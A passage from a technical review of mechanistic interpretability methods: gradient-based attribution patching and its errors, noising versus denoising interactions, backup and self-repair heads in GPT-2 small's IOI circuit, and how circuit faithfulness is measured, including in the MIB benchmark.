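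| Method | Backward passes per head and prompt | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 18.1% |
| GIM | 1 | 54.7% |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2 | 12.0% |
| Integrated Hessians (adds half the second-order term) | 10 | 10.2% |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | 10 | 3.3% |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 10 | 3.0% |

The one-step correction removes only a third of the error here. The two most accurate methods take ten backward passes per head, whereas a real patch takes one forward run and has no error. These two methods are useful for studying why estimates fail, but for a single head there is no reason to prefer them to a real patch.

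A correction saves time only if one calculation serves many heads. Zhang and Wang describe a way to do this, and report 1.1 seconds per prompt for all components of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.4 seconds for plain attribution patching. But when $\delta$ covers all heads, the product $H\delta$ also contains terms for pairs of heads. In the $ab$ example, these terms change each head's score from 1, which was correct, to 1.5. The joint calculation can therefore quickly flag plain estimates that may be wrong, but it doesn't give an exact correction for each head.

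They recommend correcting only the heads that the reliability score flags. But the score already contains the second-order term, so computing it for a head also gives the one-step correction for that head. It makes more sense to use the flags to decide which heads to actually patch.

### The case of head 4.11

One head in the IOI circuit shows what a poor estimate can cost. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of all 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts, with a name swap as the corruption, and compared them with real patches. They measured the log-probability of the right name. Head 4.11 came out as follows:

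| | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With second-order correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The estimate is too small by a factor of 4.4. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3, so it flags the head. The correction recovers less than half of the missing effect.

Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues class it as a previous-token head. (Zhang and Wang also swap the original labels for 9.9 and 10.7, calling 9.9 the negative name mover and 10.7 the name mover.) The class matters for explaining the error because a previous-token head affects the answer through the induction heads' attention and later through the name movers' attention. Either softmax could be nearly flat at the starting point, as in the example with scores of 6 and 0. This explanation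 is a guess based on the known circuit, and nobody seems to have tested it on this head.

Using log-probability as the output measure probably causes only a small part of the problem. On neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, switching from log-probability to the logit difference reduced attribution patching's error only from 40.9% to 38.9%.

The top 15, top 20 and top 26 of the gradient ranking each contained all but one of the heads that real patching placed there. The missing head must be 4.11 in all three cases, since its estimated rank was 27, and the correction raised the overlap to 100% by recovering it. Over all 144 heads, the correction barely changed the rank correlation with real patching, which was 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

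Missing a single head can still matter a great deal. Head 4.11 had the 27th highest estimate, so an experimenter who kept only the top 26, to match the size of the published circuit, would have dropped it, leaving only head 2.2 to represent the connection from S1 to S1+1.

### Paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts

Every method so far needs a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one. Zhang and colleagues propose spectral circuit analysis, which uses paraphrases instead. They reason that the gradients for several wordings of one sentence should agree where they reflect the task and differ where they reflect the wording. The method takes gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations:

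1. Take 100 IOI sentences with five paraphrases each. One might begin "Following Mary and John's trip to the store". Compute the gradient of the task's measure for every paraphrase, and average over the five.
2. In each layer, separate the attention weights from the MLP weights. Apply a singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients in each group, and keep the main directions, enough to account for 95% of their squared size.
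3. For each head, measure how strongly its value and output matrices take part in these directions, adjusted for the number of weights.
4. Multiply the result by the consistency of the group, which is 1 if all 100 gradients point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

On GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the published IOI circuit, as do EAP-IG's. The three name movers have an average rank of 2.3, close to the best possible value of 2, compared with 6.3 under EAP-IG. The method does worse further down the list, and its average precision is 0.694, compared with 0.86 or more for the EAP methods. The difference comes mainly from induction and duplicate-token heads, which EAP places between ranks 15 and 50. These heads carry two of the circuit's five connections between tokens, so the method is better at finding where the model produces the answer than at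 tracing how it detects the repeated name.

The scoring may explain part of this. Consistency is the same for every head in a layer and peaks in layers 6 to 8, which puts the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 at a disadvantage. IOI is also one of the noisier tasks for this approach. Gradients for paraphrases of the same sentence differed 57% as much as gradients for different sentences, the second-highest ratio among the paper's twelve tasks.

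With this method, an experimenter still has to choose a wrong name for the logit difference and prepare paraphrases that keep the meaning and the last token. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft templates, then checked them by hand and with scripts. The scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover. An experimenter still has to intervene to learn how a head affects the answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using their results to choose where to patch.

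### Screening, flagging and patching

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there is little reason to estimate anything, since patching them all takes 144 runs per prompt pair. Gradients are worth using for connections, for heads at separate positions, and for much larger models. A sensible routine for connections would be:

1. Screen every connection with EAP, using matched prompts and the logit difference. Keep the scores for individual prompts, because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.
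2. Compute the reliability score and flag connections above 0.3. Also flag those with an estimate near zero and a large second-order term, since the ratio is unstable there.
3. Run real patches on the flagged connections and on those with the largest estimates. Use these results, not the estimates, to decide what belongs in the circuit.
4. Patch a random sample of the remaining connections. If some turn out to have large effects, lower the thresholds and repeat.

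In Zhang and Wang's timing test, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of the connections in GPT-2 small, about 2,300. Adding the connections with the 500 largest estimates would bring the total to fewer than 2,800 patches per prompt, instead of the 32,491 needed to test every connection. The random sample helps guard against errors in the estimates, but not against backup heads, which can mask an effect even when the patch is exact.

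## Heads that back up, depend on or oppose one another

A real patch avoids the error of a gradient estimate, but it can still make an important head look useless. The patch measures one head's effect while the rest of the model is in a particular state. In a different state, the same head may matter more, matter less or have the opposite effect on the answer. This is the main reason noising and denoising can rank the same heads so differently.

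### Two heads and one output

Suppose two heads each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output is the larger of the two numbers. Noising one head changes its 1 to 0, but the other head still writes 1, so the output stays at 1 and the measured effect is 0. Denoising starts with both heads at 0. Restoring either one raises the output to 1, so the measured effect is 1.

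If the output is instead the product of the two numbers, the results reverse. Noising one head changes the output from 1 × 1 to 0 × 1, an effect of 1, while denoising one head changes it from 0 × 0 to 1 × 0, an effect of 0.

Two heads that do the same job in parallel resemble what Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, because either head is enough. A head that depends on an earlier one resembles what they call an AND gate, because the output needs both. Denoising finds both heads of an OR gate in one pass, and noising finds both heads of an AND gate. An experimenter who doesn't yet know the circuit can't tell which direction to use.

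Vaidvanathan and colleagues put a number on the disagreement. Let $Y$ be the output, with a first index for the state of the head and a second for the prompt on which the rest of the model runs (1 for clean, 0 for corrupted). Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{noising effect} &= Y_{11} - Y_{01} \\
\text{denoising effect} &= Y_{10} - Y_{00} \\
\text{interaction} &= Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}
\end{aligned}
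$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. In the toy cases, the formula gives these values:

| Output | Noising one head | Denoising one head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

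The interaction is negative if the head matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and positive if it matters more.

The interaction depends on how much the change of prompt alters the head's output, how much it alters everything that bypasses the head, and how strongly the later layers combine the two. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write it as

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_{\text{head}}^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_{\text{bypass}}$$

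where each $\delta$ is a change between the two prompts and $\bar H$ is an average of the Hessian. The error of attribution patching has a similar form, but with the head's own change on both sides. A gradient estimate can therefore be exact while the interaction is large. With the product, for example, the gradient gives the correct effect of 1 on the clean prompt and the correct effect of 0 on the corrupted one. The reliability score for gradient estimates would not flag either result, although the two directions disagree completely.

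### After the name movers are gone

The name movers and their backups are the best-known OR-like structure in GPT-2 small. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, and Wang and colleagues found that two changes compensated for the loss. Some heads that had contributed slightly before became the main contributors. The negative name movers also opposed "Mary" less strongly, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

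Wang and colleagues did not know how this happens, but they suggested that dropout might be the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network might learn to work without any one part.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in other models. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's top answer.

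In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower it by only about 0.6. An experimenter would still see an effect, but would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

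"The Hydra Effect" names this behavior after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The paper doesn't establish why training would produce it, which is puzzling because nobody ablates layers when the model is in normal use. One conjecture is that training sometimes damages a component, which would favor models that can work without it.

### Self-repair of single heads

These experiments ablated whole layers on a narrow kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's logit minus the change expected from removing only the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

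Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore hide tokens with no repair and tokens with too much.

Part of the repair needs no other head at all. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number $S$, which is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. If no other component changes, the change in the logit is

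$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 (measured from the average logit), the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost. For the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the same rescaling would restore only about 0.07. The rescaling therefore affects the logit difference less than it affects the logit of a single token.

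Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough because such ratios are unstable. How often removing a head shortens the residual stream depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on the 2% of tokens where the head helped most, the residual stream became shorter on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

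Another part of the repair comes from single MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head writes, and stop doing so when the head writes nothing. In one example, on over 40% of the tokens tested, the top repairing neuron in the last MLP layer of Llama-7B made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. The neurons differ between prompts, so removing a fixed set of them would not stop the repair.

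Noising and denoising can give the same effect size despite this kind of cancellation. Suppose a head writes 1 and a later neuron always writes −0.7 times the head's output. Noising the head lowers the output by 0.3 and denoising it raises the output by 0.3, so the interaction is zero. Only path patching, which holds the neuron fixed, measures the head's direct contribution of 1. If the neuron worked only on the clean prompt, denoising the head would raise the output by 1 and noising it would lower the output by 0.3, an interaction of −0.7.

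The backup name movers may not be specialised replacements. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names in ordinary text without any ablation. The heads began to move names in the IOI task as well when the experimenters gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads respond to the same sign that a name is due, and the first to act removes it. The evidence is mixed, however, because Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements of this kind.

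### Noising and denoising the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all four outputs in the formula for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair had an ordinary IOI prompt and a pABC prompt from the same template. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for some heads, with their ranks among all 144. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

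| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank, denoising | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
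| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising makes the name movers look much less important than denoising does. Head 9.9 has by far the largest denoising effect, but its noising effect is only about a ninth of that. Head 9.6 appears harmful under noising, and only the two negative name movers rank below it. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also fall, from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128 under noising.

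Denoising misses almost all the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, with an effect of only 0.020. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, ranks first under noising but has no helpful effect under denoising. The other three S-inhibition heads still rank between 7th and 10th under denoising.

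The reason is probably the same as when Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO. Without "Mary" in the prompt, only a restored name mover can bring the name back. The position information and the name itself act something like the two inputs to an AND gate. The negative name movers may also oppose a restored name mover less than usual, because they normally read "Mary" from the prompt, where it is now missing. That would help explain the large negative interaction of 9.9, but it is a conjecture.

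Neither direction alone would therefore find all five connections between tokens in the circuit. Denoising with pABC mainly finds the one from IO to END, and noising is much better at finding those that involve S1 and S2. The denoising effect also varies a lot across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

### When the two directions agree

Noising and denoising agree much more closely with swapped names than with pABC prompts (a rank correlation of 0.919 instead of 0.509). Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to the similarity of the two prompts, since smaller changes produce smaller interactions. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation is 0.996. The correlation is only 0.15 for IOI with pABC prompts in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 for the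 greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

For IOI with swapped names, symmetry is a second possible explanation. The corrupted prompt is also an IOI prompt, with the opposite answer. Noising a head with one prompt of the pair as the clean prompt is therefore the same experiment as denoising it with the other as the clean prompt, except that the sign of the logit difference is reversed. If the dataset contains each pair in both orders equally often, noising and denoising must have equal average effects, however the heads interact.

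High agreement therefore doesn't show that a circuit has no backups. Suppose two heads each write 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", and the output is their sum, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The heads are redundant, because replacing either 1 with a neutral 0 leaves the output at 1. But with a name swap, noising one head lowers the output from 1 to 0, and denoising one raises it from −1 to 0, so both effects are 1 and the interaction is zero. To reveal the redundancy, an experimenter needs a corruption such as pABC that removes the answer without supplying the opposite one.

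Tests on artificial models can also mislead because those models may have almost no interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 small transformers that Tracr had compiled from explicit programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero. A method that works well on such models may still fail on a trained model with strong interactions.

### Pairs and groups

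The interaction in the formula compares one head with everything else together, so it doesn't show which other heads are responsible. For that, an experimenter has to ablate two heads or two groups together. The cross-interaction of A and B is the noising effect of both minus the two separate effects:

$$\text{cross-interaction}(A,B) = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

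This gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when the output is the larger of two numbers, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when it is their product. These signs are the opposite of those in the earlier table. The cross-interaction is positive for two helpful heads that back each other up, since each matters more once the other is removed, and negative for two helpful heads that depend on each other.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repetition. All 36 pairs had a negative cross-interaction, as the circuit predicts. The strongest was −0.503, for heads 8.6 and 5.5. Noising these two heads separately reduces performance by 1.21 and 1.08. Noising both reduces it by about 1.79, less than the sum of roughly 2.30, because 8.6 carries less useful information once 5.5 is corrupted.

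The results for the backup name movers are more surprising. The table compares the effects of noising them in the normal model with the effects after all three name movers had been noised.

| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
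| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | reads IO and S1 equally | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | reads IO and S1 equally | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | reads S2 and writes negatively | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.2 | prefers S1 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that seemed to be typical backups hardly change. Among the backup heads, 11.2 changes most, and it works against the right answer in the normal model. Negative name mover 10.7 changes even more, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the compensation therefore seems to come from heads opposing the right answer less, rather than from other heads taking over the name movers' role.

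This is consistent with the original experiment. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads for having a large enough direct effect after the knockout, and a head that was already contributing before it can also meet that criterion. Head 9.0 could hardly respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, since it is in the same layer. The measurements also differed, because Wang and colleagues inserted means and measured direct effects, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted activations from single pABC prompts and let all later components respond.

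For a harmful head, a positive cross-interaction can indicate dependence. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, as the name movers do. Without 8.6, the effect of 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Both effects rise towards zero, so the cross-interactions are positive, as they would be for a backup. To tell dependence from backup, an experimenter has to look at the effects before and after, as well as their difference.

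The paper's appendix also shows redundancy among MLP layers. In the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107. The cross-interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, is 0.216, so each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated. The original study of that circuit described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain, but did not ablate them together.

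### Twenty-six heads against all 144

The same arithmetic works for large groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the model's heads into the 26 in the published circuit and the 118 outside it, and noised each group at all token positions:

| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups worked independently, the damage from noising all the heads would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual damage is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. Noising all the heads does less damage than noising only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

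With every head noised, attention can't move any information about "Mary" or "John" to END. The final vector there is the same as in the corrupted run, so the average logit difference should be close to zero. The normal run's average must then have been about 3.7. Noising only the circuit must bring it down to about −1.1, so without the circuit, the remaining heads push the prediction towards "John".

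The same 118 heads therefore help when the circuit is intact and do harm when it is already noised. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and *raises* it by 1.08 in the second. An estimate of how much these heads contribute means little unless it specifies the state of the circuit. A large drop after ablating a circuit also overstates how much of the answer came from it, because part of the drop comes from heads that now push towards the wrong name.

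### Running both directions, then groups

On GPT-2 small, an experimenter can test for these effects with a few extra runs:

1. Noise and denoise every head on the same prompt pairs, and compute the interaction. This takes 288 patched runs per pair. Use a corruption that removes the answer, such as pABC, as well as one that swaps it.
2. Look separately at heads with a large effect in only one direction. A head that matters only under noising probably needs something that the corrupted prompt lacks. A head that matters mainly under denoising may have backups, or opponents that work only on the clean prompt.
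3. Ablate a whole group of heads that seem to do the same job, such as all heads that copy a name to END. Keep the group ablated and repeat the noising sweep. Heads whose effects change are candidates for backups, dependents or opponents.
4. Compare each important head's direct effect, from path patching, with its total effect. This finds cancellation that is the same in both directions.

Ordinary mean ablation can't replace the first step because the mean isn't the head's output on any prompt, so there is no matching corrupted run in which to restore the head. Zero ablation is worse because it changes the length of the residual stream most. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed, or patching only selected paths, to keep this change in length from affecting the results.

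The third step depends on a good guess about which heads belong together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test one by one, but the circuit's 26 heads alone form about 67 million possible groups. Attention patterns and copying tests can suggest groups without any ablation, as they did for the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues propose the signs and sizes of the interactions as a further guide. But the three supposed backups all have negative interactions, as backups should, and only the group ablation showed that they don't replace the name movers.

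## Testing a set of components as a whole

Even accurate measurements of separate effects give only a list of heads or connections. To test whether the listed components account for the behaviour, an experimenter keeps them, ablates everything else and measures the logit difference again. The experimenter can't predict this result from the separate effects, because the effect of ablating components together isn't the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

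### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues test a circuit in three ways. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference on IOI prompts when every head outside $C$ outputs its pABC mean. $K$ is a set of heads in the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without them.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{faithfulness gap} &= |F(M) - F(C)| \\
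\text{incompleteness of } C \text{ for } K &= |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \\
\text{minimality score of head } v \text{ for } K &= |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|
\end{aligned}
$$

A circuit is faithful if the gap between its score and the full model's is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%. The test is stricter than a list of 26 heads suggests, because each head keeps its real output only at the positions where it belongs to the circuit, which is 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The MLP layers run as usual.

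Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal a missing backup. Suppose two separate chains of heads can each do the whole task. A circuit that contains only the first chain is perfectly faithful, but it describes half of the mechanism. If the experimenter removes the first chain from both the circuit and the model, the empty circuit fails while the model still succeeds through the second chain, so the incompleteness score is large. A complete circuit has a small score for every possible $K$.

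Since 26 heads form about 67 million sets, Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the score, found sets that scored up to 3.09, nearly all of the normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common. The published circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test.

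Minimality is meant to exclude useless heads. Each head $v$ must have a high score for at least one $K$, which the experimenter may choose separately for each head. In the example with two chains, removing a head from one chain has no effect while the other chain is intact, but it does have an effect once the other chain is in $K$. Every head in the IOI circuit scored at least 0.036, which is 1% of the normal logit difference, usually with the rest of its class as $K$. This threshold is low, and a head can meet it without having any measurable effect in a normal run.

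A smaller circuit of 13 heads shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. Its faithfulness gap is only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. But when the name movers are removed, the whole model loses just 5% of its logit difference, whereas the small circuit has no other heads that copy a name. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes exposed this weakness. The greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits, so its results don't favour the larger one.

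A quicker check is to ablate the circuit itself and see whether the rest of the model fails. *MIB* warns that this is poor evidence of completeness, since ablating only part of a circuit can ruin performance.

### Scores above 100%

Most papers report faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. In an invented example where contributions simply add up, a group of helpful heads adds 5 to the model's logit difference, two harmful heads subtract 1 each, and some minor heads add 1 in total.

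| Heads kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 100% |
| Helpful group and both harmful heads | 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 75% |
| Helpful group and one harmful head | 5 − 1 = 4 | 100% |
| Helpful group only | 5 | 125% |

Dropping both harmful heads raises the score above 100%, although the circuit now describes less of the model. The third row's perfect score is more misleading, because the effects of leaving out a harmful head and the minor heads cancel. A similar cancellation may explain why the 13-head circuit comes so close to the full model, since it leaves out both the negative name movers and the backup heads.

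A score of 125% is therefore better than one of 75% only if the aim is to find heads that are good at the task, rather than to explain what the model does.

### One circuit with many scores

The 87% also depends on how the original team ran the test. Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. They compared three choices:

- **The unit.** Ablating all connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than ablating all heads outside it.
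- **The substitute.** Activations from single pABC prompts gave lower scores than means over 100 such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- **Token positions.** Scores fell when the test ignored the positions at which the circuit places its heads and connections.

Across these combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below zero means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name.

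Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the version that ablates connections and separates positions fits their claim best. Its median score was well over 100%. Ablating connections differs from ablating whole components mainly because it also cuts the unlisted connections between circuit heads. A higher score therefore suggests that some of these connections normally reduce the logit difference, though Miller and colleagues don't identify which ones.

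The circuit's score also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4.5 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2.75 / 3.25, or 85%. Averaging the two separate ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially.

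Scores vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. Scores were systematically higher for prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary … John") than for those that name the indirect object first. A good average can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit does far too well with prompts on which it fails, and Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst cases.

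The score that means "no information left" depends on what replaces the activations. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to say which of three sports a player is known for. If the experimenter replaces every activation with its mean, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. If the replacements come from a player of a different sport, the model is never right, because they favor a wrong answer. A circuit that restores accuracy to 40% is therefore about 7 points above the baseline when means are used, but 40 points above it when another player's activations are used.

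Miller and colleagues list the methods of seven well-known circuit studies, no two of which made the same choices. A circuit that scores 95% in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 87% in another. Comparing them requires running both through the same test, with the same prompts, substitute, unit, treatment of positions and way of averaging.

### A common test for search methods

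*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes most of these choices. It covers four tasks, including IOI, and four models, including GPT-2 small. This part of the benchmark compares circuit-finding methods rather than individual circuits.

Its IOI data consist of 40,000 sentences, split equally into training, validation, public test and private test sets. The sentences use 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and no two sets share a name, an object or a template. GPT-2 small completes 92% of the sentences correctly when its prediction can be any token, and 99% when the prediction is limited to the two names.

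Each sentence comes with eight altered versions. The circuit tests use one that replaces only the second mention of the subject, so that "Nick and John … Nick" becomes "Nick and John … Bob". The benchmark calls this version ABC, which differs from pABC, where all three names are new. The ablation therefore removes the information that "Nick" is repeated but keeps both candidate names in the prompt. As the earlier experiments with different corruptions showed, this favours heads that detect the repetition or pass on that information.

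Faithfulness here takes account of what the model can do with everything ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 1 (invented numbers again), then $f$ is 2/3, compared with 3/4 for the plain ratio.

A search method ranks connections, and the experimenter decides how many to keep. The benchmark therefore computes $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the curve in two numbers:

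$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find helpful connections. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, including behaviour that lowers performance. CPR uses circuits made of the connections with the highest scores, while CMD uses those with the largest absolute scores.

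These are the results for IOI in GPT-2 small on the public test set:

| Method | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 2.28 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 2.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.72 |
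| EAP with means as substitutes | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| EAP with optimal constants | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Attribution patching of single neurons | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Exact patching ranks first on both measures, as it did on the private set. Its lead over the gradient methods on CMD is tiny. The scores for random rankings help explain why. If a ranking restores nothing until the circuit has half of the connections, and $f$ then rises to 1 at the full model, the areas are exactly 0.25 and 0.75. Half of each score thus comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections, and only a hundredth from circuits with 1% or fewer, the ones researchers try to interpret. A method that restored nothing up to 1% and everything from 2% on would still have a CMD of about 0.015. A difference of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small circuit.

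CPR separates the methods more clearly. A value of 2.28 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged over all sizes, is more than twice the full model's. This happens because the ranking puts harmful connections last. Plain gradients score only 1.20, but averaging them along a path between the prompts closes most of the gap to 2.28.

Exact patching sometimes does worse than gradient methods. On IOI in the Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, its CMD is 0.49, compared with 0.01 and 0.03 for the two versions of EAP-IG. The benchmark also includes a small six-layer model that researchers trained to implement a known, simplified IOI circuit. Measured by the area under the curve of true against false positives, exact patching scores 0.28 on this model, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.81 for the best gradient method. One possible reason is that exact patching is slow,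 so the researchers ran it on fewer prompts. Another is that it measures each connection separately, while the test removes many together. Gradient methods also estimate each connection separately, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The low scores for means and optimal constants call for the same caution. The benchmark always tests circuits with activations from altered prompts, which favors searches that used those activations. Neuron circuits are also at a disadvantage, because keeping a neuron counts as keeping a share of all the connections that leave its layer, so these circuits reach the limit on connections quickly.

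### The same circuit on altered prompts

High faithfulness on one kind of sentence may not carry over to others. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on two kinds of prompt that should make it fail, with 200 generated prompts of each kind. A "DoubleIO" prompt inserts a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual prompt, so that both names are repeated. A "TripleIO" prompt adds a third "Mary". A mechanism that discards the repeated name has no clear answer on DoubleIO prompts and should discard "Mary" on TripleIO prompts.

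| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

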